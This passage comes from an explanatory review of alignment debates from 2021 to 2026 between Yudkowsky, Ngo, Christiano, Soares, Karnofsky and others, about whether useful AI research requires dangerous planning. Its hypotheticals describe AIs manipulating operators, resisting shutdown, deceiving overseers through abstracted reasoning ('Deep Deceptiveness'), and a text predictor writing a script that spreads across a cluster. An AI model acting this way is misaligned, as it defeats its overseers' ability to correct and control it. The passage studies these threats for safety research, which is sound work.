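| Explaining data from a particle collider that the AI neither built nor ran | Hypotheses about the physical world | Perhaps less dangerous than active science, but still not enough for a pivotal act |
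| Active science | Experiments chosen for their consequences | Significantly harder to make safe than theorem-proving |
| Engineering nanosystems | New engineering that nobody can cheaply simulate in full detail | Lethally dangerous, but powerful enough for a pivotal act |
| Solving alignment | Writing AI code and modelling human psychology | More dangerous than engineering nanosystems |

Ngo thought these requirements came in degrees. He said an AI would need much less causal influence on the world to do good science than to run a company, and might have only a shallow grasp of how to exert any. Yudkowsky answered that the amount mattered less than the machinery behind it. For someone in the sixteenth century, he said, making one dose of an mRNA vaccine would have been about as hard as making a hundred million, because both would take the same technology. The point is less obvious for planning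 than for vaccines, since many systems can look a few steps ahead in one subject and can't plan at all in another. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this, which he described as reasoning about causes in a single preprogrammed domain, in a separate part of the system.

They disagreed in a similar way about whether a scientific AI would model itself. Ngo thought an AI would find it hard to acquire a self-model without strong pressure from training. Yudkowsky distinguished the question of whether science requires a self-model from the question of whether developers would build an AI so close to having one that training could easily produce it. An AI can lack a self-model and still be close to having one, just as an AI that drives only red cars can be nearly able to drive blue ones.

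### Plans for hypothetical problems

On 8 September, Ngo tried to separate making plans from pursuing goals. He asked about a system that makes much better plans than any person but only writes them down, like Karnofsky's tool. Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to select them. He saw no obvious difference in safety between an AI sending its DNA design for a nanosystem straight to a laboratory and a person retyping that design into an email.

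Ngo then brought up the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see. It recognises objects without picking the answer that would have the best results, and he suggested that a planner might choose plans in a similar way. Yudkowsky said this was like asking for water that isn't wet. He argued that a plan is a path through time to an outcome, so anything that outputs working plans must somehow pick out paths that lead there. He considered this selection consequentialist, whatever kind of system does it. He illustrated this with an imaginary time machine that has no mind and emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. If building nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is true whether or not the machine wants anything.

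Soares expanded on this in his notes by imagining a business plan that almost always succeeds, whatever competitors do. It would have to include ways to notice obstacles and get round them, perhaps by analysing rivals' psychology and exploiting their weaknesses. Such a plan would be worrying regardless of who or what wrote it.

Ngo refined his example to a planner that would receive a goal and a description of a situation, possibly hypothetical, and return a plan for achieving the goal there. He thought such a system would do consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist itself, because it would not choose its words to get anything. Yudkowsky accepted the design as coherent and said it could be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He argued that training on imaginary problems might produce a system that cares about more than imaginary problems, just as natural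 selection produced people who don't explicitly aim at reproductive success. A plan that would kill the operators or corrupt their minds in the imagined situation might also do so in the real one. And if someone described the actual world to the planner as a hypothetical, it would plan for the actual world without any internal change, and one more line of code could send that plan to be carried out.

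The worry about training is a guess about what gradient descent would find, though a reasonable one given the example of natural selection. The point about one extra line of code shows that people could easily turn the planner into an agent, which is a different danger from the planner deceiving them. Even before that step, somebody has to give the planner the real situation to get a pivotal act out of it, because a plan for an imaginary world doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Ngo's design still has an advantage then, because the planner has no aim that would lead it to mislead its readers. Whether they can spot a deadly step in an honest plan depends on whether they understand the plan, as with Karnofsky's tool.

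Ngo suggested that training might get an AI to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1% would be lethal in a system designing nanosystems. If the design took a month, the AI would spend about seven hours thinking about the operators. He also doubted that the AI's internals would divide neatly into these parts. For the paperclip machine, making paperclips and deceiving the people nearby are both outputs that lead to paperclips.

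Ngo thought there might be much less room for manipulation if the AI could output only a short, broad plan. Yudkowsky answered that he could write a safe program that printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He said the danger comes from how hard the AI has to work to find the plan. But difficulty alone can't explain the danger, because he also thought that getting a proof of the ABC Conjecture, a very hard problem, might be comparatively safe. The argument is strongest where the difficulty comes from predicting how a complicated world will respond, especially one that includes people.

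### A cat that searches without planning

If the work is what matters, it may be hard to say which part of a system does the searching. Ngo asked where the search happens in an animal, and suggested that in a cat it happens between the part of the brain that sees the mouse and the part that moves the limbs. Yudkowsky replied that a cat, as far as anyone can easily see, doesn't imagine plans across many subjects. Evolution built the cat's brain, and each time the cat fails to catch a mouse, small adjustments may occur all over that brain. Later the cat uses the adjusted parts much as a program looks up stored patterns. Past successes and failures shaped all these parts to work together to catch mice, so none of them needs to run a search, and someone who inspected each neuron might not find one.

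The cat is close to an amortised policy. Yudkowsky counted it as a "baby consequentialist" because it gets similar results even when its surroundings change. In this sense of the word, a network's behaviour can be consequentialist even if the network compares no alternatives when it runs. That makes his position harder to refute with evidence from inside a network, but also less informative about what such a network would do in a new situation.

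Yudkowsky thought that explicit search made a difference and was part of why people have spaceships and cats don't. A commenter quoted a 2007 essay in which he described an experiment with chimpanzees. The experiment used two chains of locked transparent boxes, one leading to food and the other to nothing, with each box holding the key to the next. Chimpanzees could learn to choose the right first key by working backwards from the food. As far as Yudkowsky knew, only primates could do this.

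A later comment by Yudkowsky also fits this distinction. He mocked an imagined paper that trains a system to learn only from situations it has already met, without being able to imagine new ones. The paper leaves out any lessons about being shut down, then reports that the system did not learn to avoid shutdown. His point was that such results don't carry over to powerful agents. But the example also suggests that a purely cat-like system could lack a dangerous tendency because it never had the relevant experience. Ngo could accept everything Yudkowsky said about cats and still hope that such a system would be useful enough.

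### The beaver and the nanoengineer

Ngo pointed out that AIs already outperformed people at quite a few tasks, even though their search wasn't general enough for them to even try to take over the world. He asked what separated a chess player from something that could colonise galaxies. Part of Yudkowsky's answer was the ability to learn new domains. Natural selection never trained people to breathe underwater or fly into space, yet they found ways to do both.

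Yudkowsky then raised the opposite possibility, that an AI might build nanotechnology the way a beaver builds dams, using specialised learning abilities without any general one. He doubted this because animals lack many human abilities that would surely help them. No animal smelts iron to make itself claws, for example. But he admitted that such comparisons are unreliable, since no animal plays chess and AIs do. Ngo added that some things, such as spinning wheels, are easy for engineers but very hard for evolution, and that people could fill the gaps in a less general AI's abilities. Yudkowsky's verdict on whether an AI could be superhuman only at nanosystems was "Perhaps, but not by default".

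Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Ngo asked how solving protein folding differs from designing nanotechnology that, for example, assembles itself into a computer. Yudkowsky said their disagreement might depend on this question. If designing protein factories that build nanofactories, which in turn build nanomachines, took no new kind of thinking, developers could perhaps do it with an AlphaFold 3 as safe as AlphaFold 2. He did not believe they could, but he described one of the more plausible "miracles" as gradient descent combining vast numbers of shallow patterns into a nanoengineer that never learns enough to see the bigger picture with people in it.

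In the third talk he said that part of the missing difficulty was inventing an engineering discipline in a domain where fully detailed simulations take too much compute to run in large numbers. AlphaFold 2 only has to predict a shape, while a nanoengineer has to choose among designs by what they will do, including in cases that no experiment has covered. This difference does not show that the designer must understand people. A reader of the first two talks suggested giving the AI only physics and chemistry and then testing its designs in isolation. This would help with a specified part, but someone would still have to work out how to use the parts to achieve something outside the test environment.

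Ngo also suggested comparing how much extra reward an AI nanoengineer would get from modelling people and from becoming better at nanoengineering. If modelling people added little reward, training would do little to teach it. Yudkowsky replied that evolution never rewarded humans for nuclear engineering either, yet humans learned it. Ngo answered that this happened only because people have to keep learning new goals every generation. The exchange ended there, although it bears directly on whether training on a narrow task produces general skill.

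### Coherence and the demand for predictions

Yudkowsky's case for a common structure behind these skills relied on what he calls coherence. Suppose someone trades five oranges for two apples, then trades the two apples for four oranges, and so ends up one orange poorer. A plan with many steps works only if the steps don't undo each other in this way. Soares compared such a plan to a laser, in which all the light travels together, and said that clumsy plans fail because their parts don't line up. Theorems connect this kind of consistency with having a utility function, and Yudkowsky took them to describe an ideal that any competent mind partly approximates.

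The trading example shows why a working plan can't repeatedly defeat itself. Soares noted that it leaves the plan's goal open, and he regarded that freedom as a large part of the danger. A plan that corrects for every obstacle would also tend to correct for people trying to shut the AI down. Developers therefore want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except their own attempts to stop or redirect it, and Yudkowsky thought this exception went strongly against the structure of powerful planning. But the theorems don't establish how much coherence a particular scientific task needs, or whether an AI would apply it outside that task. Soares guessed that Ngo disagreed on this point and hoped people could save the world without such highly coherent planning.

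In the third talk, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether Yudkowsky trusted this idea too much. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had written at length about AIs that rapidly improve themselves. Developers had since made AI much more capable by using bigger networks and more computing power. Yudkowsky answered that his argument had been about what happens once an AI is capable enough, and that he had missed a simpler route to progress. Ngo thought the same might happen with consequentialism. Yudkowsky could be right that a very strong planner is dangerous, but other factors could shape the systems that come before it. Yudkowsky agreed that another surprise was possible, but said that expecting one to help in this particular way was like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball had matched.

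Ngo asked what successful new predictions the theory of expected utility had made, since scientists often overestimate how well a beautiful theory fits what they already know. An action's expected utility is the average of how much an agent values each possible outcome, weighted by how likely that outcome is. Yudkowsky replied that the theory mostly makes familiar predictions, such as that people want some things more than others and that, if a regulation stops them from making money one way, they look for another. He also cited the Apollo programme as evidence, because creatures that evolved on the savannah reached the moon. With only natural selection and humans to study, he saw no alternative to reasoning from facts already known. Ngo thought that having only two cases made the lack of new predictions more worrying.

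Neither reply seems to settle the matter. Yudkowsky is right that a theory can deserve belief without having predicted anything surprising, and he said he would have spoken with more certainty about thermodynamics. But the familiar facts he cites concern minds that already plan across many subjects, so they don't show how much scientific work a system could do before it became such a mind. He repeatedly said that he could not convey the insight behind his confidence, and that people might need exercises he did not know how to set before they could recognise consequentialism in unfamiliar forms. He may have had the insight, but readers who don't share it can't check the step that depends on it.

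In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written on 25 September, Ngo proposed a different account of generality. He argued that memorising more and more patterns requires increasingly abstract understanding, so there is a continuous spectrum from memorisation to general intelligence. He thought a major change in the underlying algorithm was unlikely between chimpanzees and humans, because their brains are very similar and diverged fairly recently. He attributed humans' advantage mainly to smaller adaptations and a culture that accumulates knowledge. AIs learn from human culture from the beginning, he reasoned, so they should not gain a sudden advantage from it later. Yudkowsky replied that a continuous spectrum doesn't guarantee that GPT-like systems can keep moving along it to human depth. He would not list the abilities they lacked, because a correct list might help someone build AGI.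 The researcher Beth Barnes commented that predicting the world and influencing it might well have more in common than chimpanzee social life and science do. If so, Ngo's comparison with chimpanzees would give less reason to expect an AI scientist with little ability to act.

### Forecasts

Their disagreement led to some claims that later events could check, and AI systems began to test several of them within a few years.

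| Forecast | Made by | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| AIs that are far from general will become superhuman at theorem-proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research | Ngo | He had no strong position on how far this would require new architectures |
| An AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days may lose coherence over a week or a month | Ngo | He offered this as one way an AI could be useful but limited |
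| An AI may prove the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends, but is unlikely to design nanomachinery that protein-built factories can make | Yudkowsky | He called these different orders of problem |
| More layers on a GPT-like network will not be enough for AGI | Yudkowsky | He said he could be wrong |
| Fewer than five years will separate roughly human-level AGI from AI that destroys the world if someone turns it up | Yudkowsky | He gave some chance to a surprise |
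| World GDP will not depart from its earlier trend before the world ends | Yudkowsky | He was not confident, but in November said he would be very pleasantly surprised by five years of systems that could dramatically raise GDP and were in use for that |
| AGI will kill everyone before companies commercialise self-driving cars | Yudkowsky | In November he withdrew "expect" and suggested "would very tentatively guess" |
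| An AI will pass an unrestricted Turing test only after the world ends | Yudkowsky | He excluded restricted versions of the test |

Some of these outcomes would do little to decide between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Both allowed for an AI that proves very hard theorems, so an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would not favour either view. Humanlike conversation alone would not settle the matter either, since Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by online anime companions capable of it. His forecast about self-driving cars depends on regulators as well as AI capabilities, and he thought bureaucracy was the main thing holding back GDP.

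Yudkowsky proposed a more demanding test, in which an AI would have to build a nanosystem or biological system that makes two strawberries identical down to the level of cells, though not molecules, and puts them on a plate. He expected that the first AI able to do this could also end the world. Safer ways of doing it might exist, but he thought developers would find them too late.

Soares suggested that much of Ngo's hope lay in a "half-capable" stage, when AIs are beyond shallow pattern-matching but not yet dangerous planners, and in which developers could practise alignment on systems that do valuable work and perhaps use them to save the world. Soares thought Yudkowsky was confident that AI would not pass through this stage slowly. Yudkowsky replied that his view did allow for a slow passage.

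## Whether systems without goals could do decisive work, 2022–2023

Soares's "half-capable" stage would help only if AIs could do enough during it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argued that they could not. He claimed that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning pivotal acts that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform and that people can't already perform without it.

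### The case against weak pivotal acts

Yudkowsky thinks an AI that could stop dangerous AI projects would be too powerful to be safe, because it would have to work out something its users were nowhere near working out themselves. Without that, its users would be deadlocked with opponents of roughly equal ability who don't want to be stopped. A more modest plan, such as having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate, wouldn't keep a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

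Developers can give an AI millions of cheap, safe practice problems, but they can't let it fail a million times at building nanotechnology. It would therefore have to use its skills far outside its training, and its alignment would have to hold there too. People also couldn't protect themselves by reading the AI's plan first. Yudkowsky argues that if they could foresee everything the plan would do, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that subject.

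The list states flatly that no weak pivotal act exists, but its argument supports only the weaker claim that nobody has found one despite looking and that there is no particular reason to expect one. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky had treated a pivotal act made only of theorems as worth looking for, so he apparently did not think he could rule it out.

### Christiano's many small contributions

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, replied two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that AI systems had a good chance of permanently taking control from people, and that it might happen abruptly. But he called the idea of a pivotal act misguided, because no single act has to solve the whole problem. AI systems could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up the opportunities an unaligned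 AI would need to grow explosively. He expected AI to help in small ways, such as suggesting ideas and finding problems with them, well before it could double the pace of AI research. By the time it could do that, he thought, it could also greatly speed up alignment research.

Christiano also pictured training differently, with AIs learning small tasks that had quick feedback. Large projects would combine these abilities, at first with many people involved, so no single AI would have to go straight from practice problems to nanotechnology. Someone would still have to divide up the work, which was also the difficulty with Drexler's services.

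Christiano thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong about checking, because in nearly every research field it is much easier to verify a result than to produce one. Some alignment research seems easy to check and some seems hard. Researchers can test a tool for reading a network's internals on small networks they already understand, but they can't directly test whether a training method will keep a much more capable AI honest, because nobody has built that AI yet.

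The small contributions also have to add up to enough. Christiano conceded that AI would also speed up the development of more powerful AI, so its help with alignment doesn't eliminate the problem. If a careless developer is only months behind, better alignment research helps only if that developer uses it or somebody stops them. Christiano was more optimistic than Yudkowsky that ordinary political influence could achieve this. Their disagreement is therefore partly about governments and companies, and evidence about what AI can do won't resolve that part.

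### How wide the useful range is

A reader of the 2021 transcript had argued for a similar hope without relying on politics. The reader reasoned that people could already do productive work on alignment but couldn't productively attempt a pivotal act, so some range of ability must be enough for superhuman alignment research but not for a pivotal act. The reader added that this range might be so narrow that AI would pass through it very quickly.

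The lower end of this range depends on what an AI needs to outdo human researchers. Speed and low cost may be enough, without deeper insight. Christiano expected these advantages to let AIs transform the world while they were still worse than people in many ways. He first wrote that AIs would also make human contributions to alignment obsolete at that stage, but he withdrew this claim when a reader questioned it. He still thought the AIs' contribution might be large compared with people's.

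The safe range ends where AI becomes dangerous, which may be before it can perform a pivotal act. For example, an AI might be able to fool the people checking its research but not to stop every other developer. Christiano thought AIs trained mainly for research would probably become superhuman at it before they became superhuman at manipulating people, which would make the safe range fairly wide. Yudkowsky considered solving alignment more dangerous than engineering nanosystems, so on his view the range might include some useful contributions but would end before AI could solve alignment.

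Developers could pass through even a wide range of ability quickly. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* thought it would be hard to stop at a system that can do research on its own but isn't yet much more competent than people. Such a system could help build its successor, so developers would have to hold back deliberately to stay in that range for long.

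### A text predictor that proposes an agent

The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) disputes the idea that a system is harmless as long as it has no goals. In its story, someone has built a very capable text predictor. The model has better intuition than any person, but it has no desires and no memory between runs. One forward pass is equivalent to about ten seconds of human thought. Its training never gave it a reason to gather resources, and it has no information about the date or how it is being run.

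The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. The user then asks for a better way, and the model answers with a short script. The script calls the model to get a list of ideas for getting paperclips. For each idea, it calls the model again to get code that carries the idea out, and the model has no memory of the first call. The script runs that code and moves on to the next idea.

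The user reads the script and decides not to run it. The essay then imagines what might have happened if the user had. The code might have crashed or placed a lot of unwanted orders. Or one run of the model might have detected that the separate runs weren't coordinating, and generated a suggestion to tell later runs how much time was left. Doing this would require it to write a new version of the parent script. Later runs could then improve that script, add error recovery, spread to other computers on the local cluster and store their results in a shared database. Eventually one branch would shut down the rest. The whole system would then pursue paperclips persistently, although the model inside it would be no smarter than before.

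The events before the user's decision in the story show that a good answer to a question can be an agent. The model needs no motive to propose one. It only needs the information that a program calling a language model can get things done, which it could learn from text. In 2021 Yudkowsky had warned that people could turn Ngo's hypothetical planner into an agent by adding a line of code. In this story the planner writes the code, and a person only has to run it.

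The rest depends on someone running the script and on the script working, which it wouldn't as printed. The model guessed the name of the command for calling it and got it wrong, as the essay notes. The script also misspells the variable that holds each idea, so it would keep asking for code to implement a blank suggestion. A programmer could fix both mistakes in a minute, and a better model might not make them. But for the script to grow as it does in the essay's scenario, many programs would have to work without correction. The script also doesn't do explicit search, because it tries every idea without predicting or comparing the results. It would have to acquire that ability as it grew.

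The essay accepts that users would find it harder to avoid running the code if the model were trying to get them to run it. A lack of goals therefore makes the model safer, at least while a person decides what to run. This protection goes away if developers connect the model to software that runs its code automatically.

The essay next considers some restrictions the user might impose. If the user forbids the model to call itself, the model proposes calling another model. If the user wants only advice for a paperclip factory, it helps invent self-replicating nanotechnology, which different instructions could turn into a weapon. If the user limits it to improving existing technology, it makes computers so much better that someone else builds a dangerous AI. In this last example, the danger does not come from the model's own agents. The essay attributes it to "optimality", meaning that a system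 that is extremely good at general tasks makes dangerous things easier to reach. This claim is much broader than the one about the script and would apply to any very productive research programme, with or without AI.

One commenter objected that the essay presented elaborate explanations of an intuition as an argument. The commenter also thought that agency and the power to optimise are clearly related on any reasonable definition. That would undermine the set-up, since a model good enough to write a successful script might also be more of an agent than the one in the story. Another reader was reminded of the story when somebody got ChatGPT to imitate a computer connected to an imaginary internet, where it simulated a chatbot like itself. This somewhat supports the idea that a text predictor can use systems like itself, but the simulated computer existed only as text and could not run anything.

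### Danger in the search itself

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) also places the danger outside the AI's motives. It paraphrases a conversation with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, who imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most plans fail, and most of those that work involve gaining resources and power, which help with almost anything. Human values are complicated, so most ways of gaining power conflict with them. This is true of the list before any AI chooses from it. Wentworth thinks the problem lies in the "raw difficulty of the search", and that people mistakenly locate it in the AI that makes the decisions.

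Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in a trillion would cure cancer, and that one in a thousand of those would do so without serious harm. An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, needs about 40 bits of selection to find a plan that works. Finding a harmless one takes about ten more bits, and the developers have to specify what counts as harmless. If they inspect the working plans themselves instead, they will read about a thousand for each harmless one, and they have to be able to recognise it.

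Wentworth's argument treats the oracle as if it picked at random from all the plans that work. An AI that learned from human writing would start with the plans people tend to suggest, and people who want to cure cancer mostly suggest experiments and clinical trials. The argument is stronger if such plans fail and the oracle has to consider less common ones, but it doesn't show how hard a task must be before that happens.

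Ngo made a related objection in the comments by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster and proving the Riemann hypothesis to founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time, but chess programs already beat grandmasters safely. Ngo was willing to accept the argument for taking over the galaxy, but asked why it should also apply to curing cancer. One reader suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo thought this made sense, but that it didn't explain why the line between safe and dangerous tasks should fall at one level of difficulty rather than at a level ten times higher.

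Others replied that a powerful enough optimiser would be dangerous even at chess, because it might drug its opponent. Ngo answered that everyone agreed about arbitrarily powerful systems. He was asking how agentic the first AI able to do each task would be, and a highly agentic AI's behaviour at chess is very little evidence of that. His point seems right, and it applies to much of the argument about oracles.

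Another commenter gave a more specific reason why an oracle might not be enough. Nobody can write out a complete plan for a chess game in advance, because it would need a reply to every possible sequence of moves. A plan for biological research would likewise need a response to every possible experimental result, and a surprising result may also require new concepts. The plan can be short only if it tells someone to run a reasoner that responds to events as they happen. If that reasoner is another AI, people have to align it. The commenter granted that enough rapid trial and error might cure cancer without such a reasoner, but knew of no pivotal act that looked that easy.

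The reasoner could also be a person who has learned from the oracle. Some readers debated how much a perfect book could improve a beginner's chess. One was confident that the former world champion Magnus Carlsen would still easily beat the beginner, who would miss captures and calculate too slowly. Another thought the book might teach a hundred new concepts that made good moves much easier to see. The first reader noted that an oracle able to write such a book might also write one that made alignment researchers far more productive, though people would still have to do the research at human speed.

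### Whether alignment research needs reflection

Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023) summarises an exchange, which began in late 2022, about an AI that would do the research itself. Both imagined an AI that could have many new insights and challenge existing paradigms. Soares was about 85% confident that training an AI for such work would make it dangerous by default. Karnofsky thought this possible but much less likely, at least with some kinds of training.

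They agreed that a powerful AI is dangerous if it pursues convergent instrumental subgoals, unless it also reliably avoids obviously unintended and harmful actions, such as releasing a bioweapon. These subgoals help with almost any other aim, and include gaining resources, keeping options open and avoiding being turned off. The question was whether an AI would first learn to pursue these subgoals or to avoid harm.

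Karnofsky proposed a training method that he considered relatively safe. Developers train a network about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 to predict text, until it can do the work of top alignment researchers. They then use about ten training episodes to get it to act exactly like one particular researcher. A fully faithful imitation would be as safe as that researcher. If this method had a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, Karnofsky would take seriously the possibility that the first powerful systems turn out safe by luck. At 10% or less, he would think developers needed some major advance.

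Soares expected the network to begin with shallow facts about Alice, such as her favourite colour or her habit of moving on to another neuron when she finishes one. These patterns might let it analyse a thousand neurons the way people had analysed ten. But eventually Alice has all her observations and no instructions about what to do next. A network that knows only her habits might analyse the first neuron again, or write at length without making progress. To predict her well, it needs patterns that work in new situations, such as forming a picture of the whole problem and finding ways around obstacles.

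One of these patterns is reflection, which means asking what one is trying to do and why. Soares thinks it is hard to separate changing a research plan to suit a goal from reconsidering the goal. An AI that reflects a lot in unfamiliar situations might end up with goals nobody intended, and the other patterns would then help it remove obstacles to those goals.

Soares thinks the network would have less chance to learn Alice's decency. She doesn't murder strangers for money, but someone who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips wouldn't either, because murder would be a bad way to do it. The network can therefore predict her behaviour in ordinary situations without learning why she behaves well. Soares also thinks an AI will notice and correct its mistakes about gaining power, but that nothing similar will correct its mistakes about values. This is related to the "sharp left turn",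 his name for a point where an AI's capabilities extend to many new domains but its alignment does not. Karnofsky said his other major disagreement with Soares and Yudkowsky was about how likely a sharp left turn is.

The step from new insights to new goals most needs support. A commenter on the *Discussion*, Karnofsky's summary, gave an example in which developers ask an AI how to keep AIs correctable, and it finds that the problem as they formulated it is impossible to solve. An AI that habitually asks why it wanted something, and how else it could get it, may then start looking for loopholes. But the commenter gave this argument much less weight than Soares did. The commenter also held that research depends mainly on finding correct partial models among an enormous number of possibilities, and that competent researchers replace the wrong ones fairly quickly. If so, an AI could do much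 of the hardest work by finding good models, and people could decide which goals to pursue.

It is also unclear how much Alice plans. Much of what people call planning may be association learned from others. A new researcher may start a project with a literature review and run a control experiment because everyone in the laboratory does. Earlier researchers found out which steps work well together, so the newcomer doesn't have to compare outcomes or think about the purpose of each step. If most human work is like this, human achievements are weaker evidence that hard tasks require a planner. A network could learn the same associations from text.

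This objection is more convincing for routine research than for when Alice has no procedure left to follow. She might borrow one from another field, but she still has to see that it fits. Someone also had to find the procedures, just as someone had to trace the roads before anyone could write the table of routes. But in science, many people could have shared that work over generations, with none of them planning very far ahead.

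### Deception without deceptive thoughts

Soares's notes *Truth and Advantage* (2023), which led to his exchange with Karnofsky, overlap with his essay "Deep Deceptiveness" (2023). The essay considers an AI that its developers have trained to avoid thoughts about deceiving them. The AI is working on nanotechnology, its operators are slowing it down, and it has learned general ways of getting around obstacles. Whenever it starts to think about deceiving the operators, its training stops it. But it might restate its problem in abstract terms, solve that version, and translate the solution back into actions that mislead the operators, without any of the earlier steps looking like deception.

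Soares argues that if deceiving the operators would help, this is a fact about the world, and a general problem solver is good at finding and using helpful facts. The argument is strong against training that only blocks particular thoughts, but weaker against training that also gets the AI to check its finished plan for deception. It also assumes an AI that looks for another route whenever one is blocked, so it gives no reason to expect deception from a reflex-like system. Someone can therefore accept the argument and still think that useful research doesn't need such general problem solving.

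### An AI just capable enough for alignment research

In "A minimal viable product for alignment" (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed that developers aim for a system in the useful range, one just capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research, and use the results to align more capable successors. They would not have to find a method themselves that works for arbitrarily powerful AI. Like Christiano, Leike relied on the claim that evaluating research is easier than producing it.

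The proposal partly answers Yudkowsky's chicken-and-egg objection, because the first AI only has to be aligned well enough for its own level of ability. But Soares would expect that AI to become dangerous around when it became useful. If he is right, people could safely use weaker AIs only for research that needs no major new insights, and would have to supply any such insights themselves.

AI systems now do some alignment research, so knowing how to judge the results has become more urgent. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it, including the AI and how developers created it. Most evaluation combines the two. A recommendation that nobody can test requires much more trust in the AI that made it than a proof does, since a proof may need little evidence about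 the AI that wrote it.

Carlsmith takes some comfort in knowing that other sciences face similar problems. These problems could also slow the automation of research into more capable AI, and companies will have commercial reasons to solve them. But he warns that the solutions may come too late, when AI is already speeding up its own development and little time is left for alignment. Mistakes may also do more harm in alignment than in other fields. Unlike a bad battery design, which usually fails in the laboratory, a bad alignment method might fail only when developers use it on an AI they can no longer correct.

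## The argument over whether capabilities or alignment generalise further, 2022–2026

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the late failure that Carlsmith warned about to happen by default. They summarise their reason as "capabilities generalise further than alignment". By 2024, at least one researcher was arguing that alignment generalises further.

### Two meanings of "further"

The claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment can mean that trained skills keep working in a wider range of situations than trained dispositions, such as honesty. Researchers could test this by putting a system that has both a trained skill and a trained disposition into less and less familiar situations and seeing which fails first.

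The slogan can also mean that training an AI on many tasks with human feedback reliably produces general skill but doesn't reliably produce the intended disposition at all. Hubinger's maze agent may have wanted red things from the start, although its training scores were the same as those of an agent that wanted doors. The relevant evidence here is how many different aims would get the same scores, and which of them training tends to produce. In one online discussion, a reader asked a defender of the slogan which meaning was intended, and the defender chose this one.

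An AI that starts lying in a new job may have been honest only in familiar settings, or it may have learned merely to avoid getting caught, and its behaviour alone may not show which. More varied training would probably help in the first case but might not in the second, because avoiding getting caught could earn full marks on the new examples too.

Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, split Soares's scenario into claims that people can accept or reject separately. The first is that an AI's capabilities extend to many domains without specific training in each. The second is that alignment techniques that worked before then stop working. The third is that people fail to intervene, either because they don't notice in time or because they can't find new techniques fast enough. The scenario would be more dangerous if skills in different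 domains all generalised at the same time, or if they did so in a sudden jump, but Krakovna and colleagues treat both of these claims as optional.

### Feedback on beliefs and feedback on goals

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that some team will build an AI that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less on its own. He thinks it probably won't need explicit training for its most skilled feats, just as evolution didn't explicitly train people to reach the moon. Soares doesn't assume that the AI will redesign itself, pointing out that people far outstrip other animals even though they can't redesign their own brains.

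Soares compares competent reasoning to a well that minds slide into from many directions. Very different training tasks teach the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making plans that work, much as many ways of counting apples teach the same arithmetic. Predictions based on a wrong belief fail, or as Yudkowsky puts it, "reality hits back." Goals get no such correction, and Soares calls the goal a free parameter of the well. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants people to flourish both need to know how steel behaves, but no experiment on steel will show either that its goal is wrong.

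Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company that trains its AI in video games and simulations. The company teaches the AI not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, and to let operators shut it down. When the AI becomes much more capable, Soares expects the lesson about bad situations to hold, because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but he expects the lesson about shutdown to fail, because being shut down gets in the way of nearly any goal.

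A researcher at the AI company Goodfire gave another example in 2026, in which training leaves a model with a habit of starting the answer to every logarithm problem with a 2. When the model later designs a bridge, its simulation goes wrong, so it looks for the error and learns to ignore the habit. Now suppose human raters have accidentally taught a model to be nice and also to make people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice this tendency too, but it can only judge it by its own values, which include the tendency itself. It might drop the manipulation or the niceness, or combine them into some new trait.

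This seems right about where corrections come from, but it doesn't show which way the model would revise itself. If niceness is by far the stronger value, the model has a reason to give up the manipulation. Some people hope that an AI that starts out roughly inclined to defer to its operators will settle on doing so. Soares replied in a follow-up essay that this idea doesn't explain how to make an AI inclined to defer, or how to make the inclination survive a large gain in capabilities.

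Some mistakes also show up much sooner than others. An error in a bridge simulation may show up within minutes, but a bad economic theory can survive for decades. An AI's skill should therefore improve less reliably by itself in subjects where mistakes take a long time to show, which may include much of alignment research. Soares's contrast between skills and goals is weaker in those subjects.

Developers give models feedback about goals by training them on data about what people prefer. One participant in a discussion of these arguments suggested that this data corrects bad goals as forcefully as reality corrects bad predictions. Another replied that it corrects whatever lowers the training score, and that an AI can raise its score by deceiving the people who rate it. Others thought this reply misdescribed training, because a reward changes a network's habits without necessarily making the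 network want rewards. Developers still have to notice when those habits are wrong, and they may misjudge them. A more hopeful participant thought that people are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases and would reliably object to a plan that kills them, but this helps only if people understand what the plan will do.

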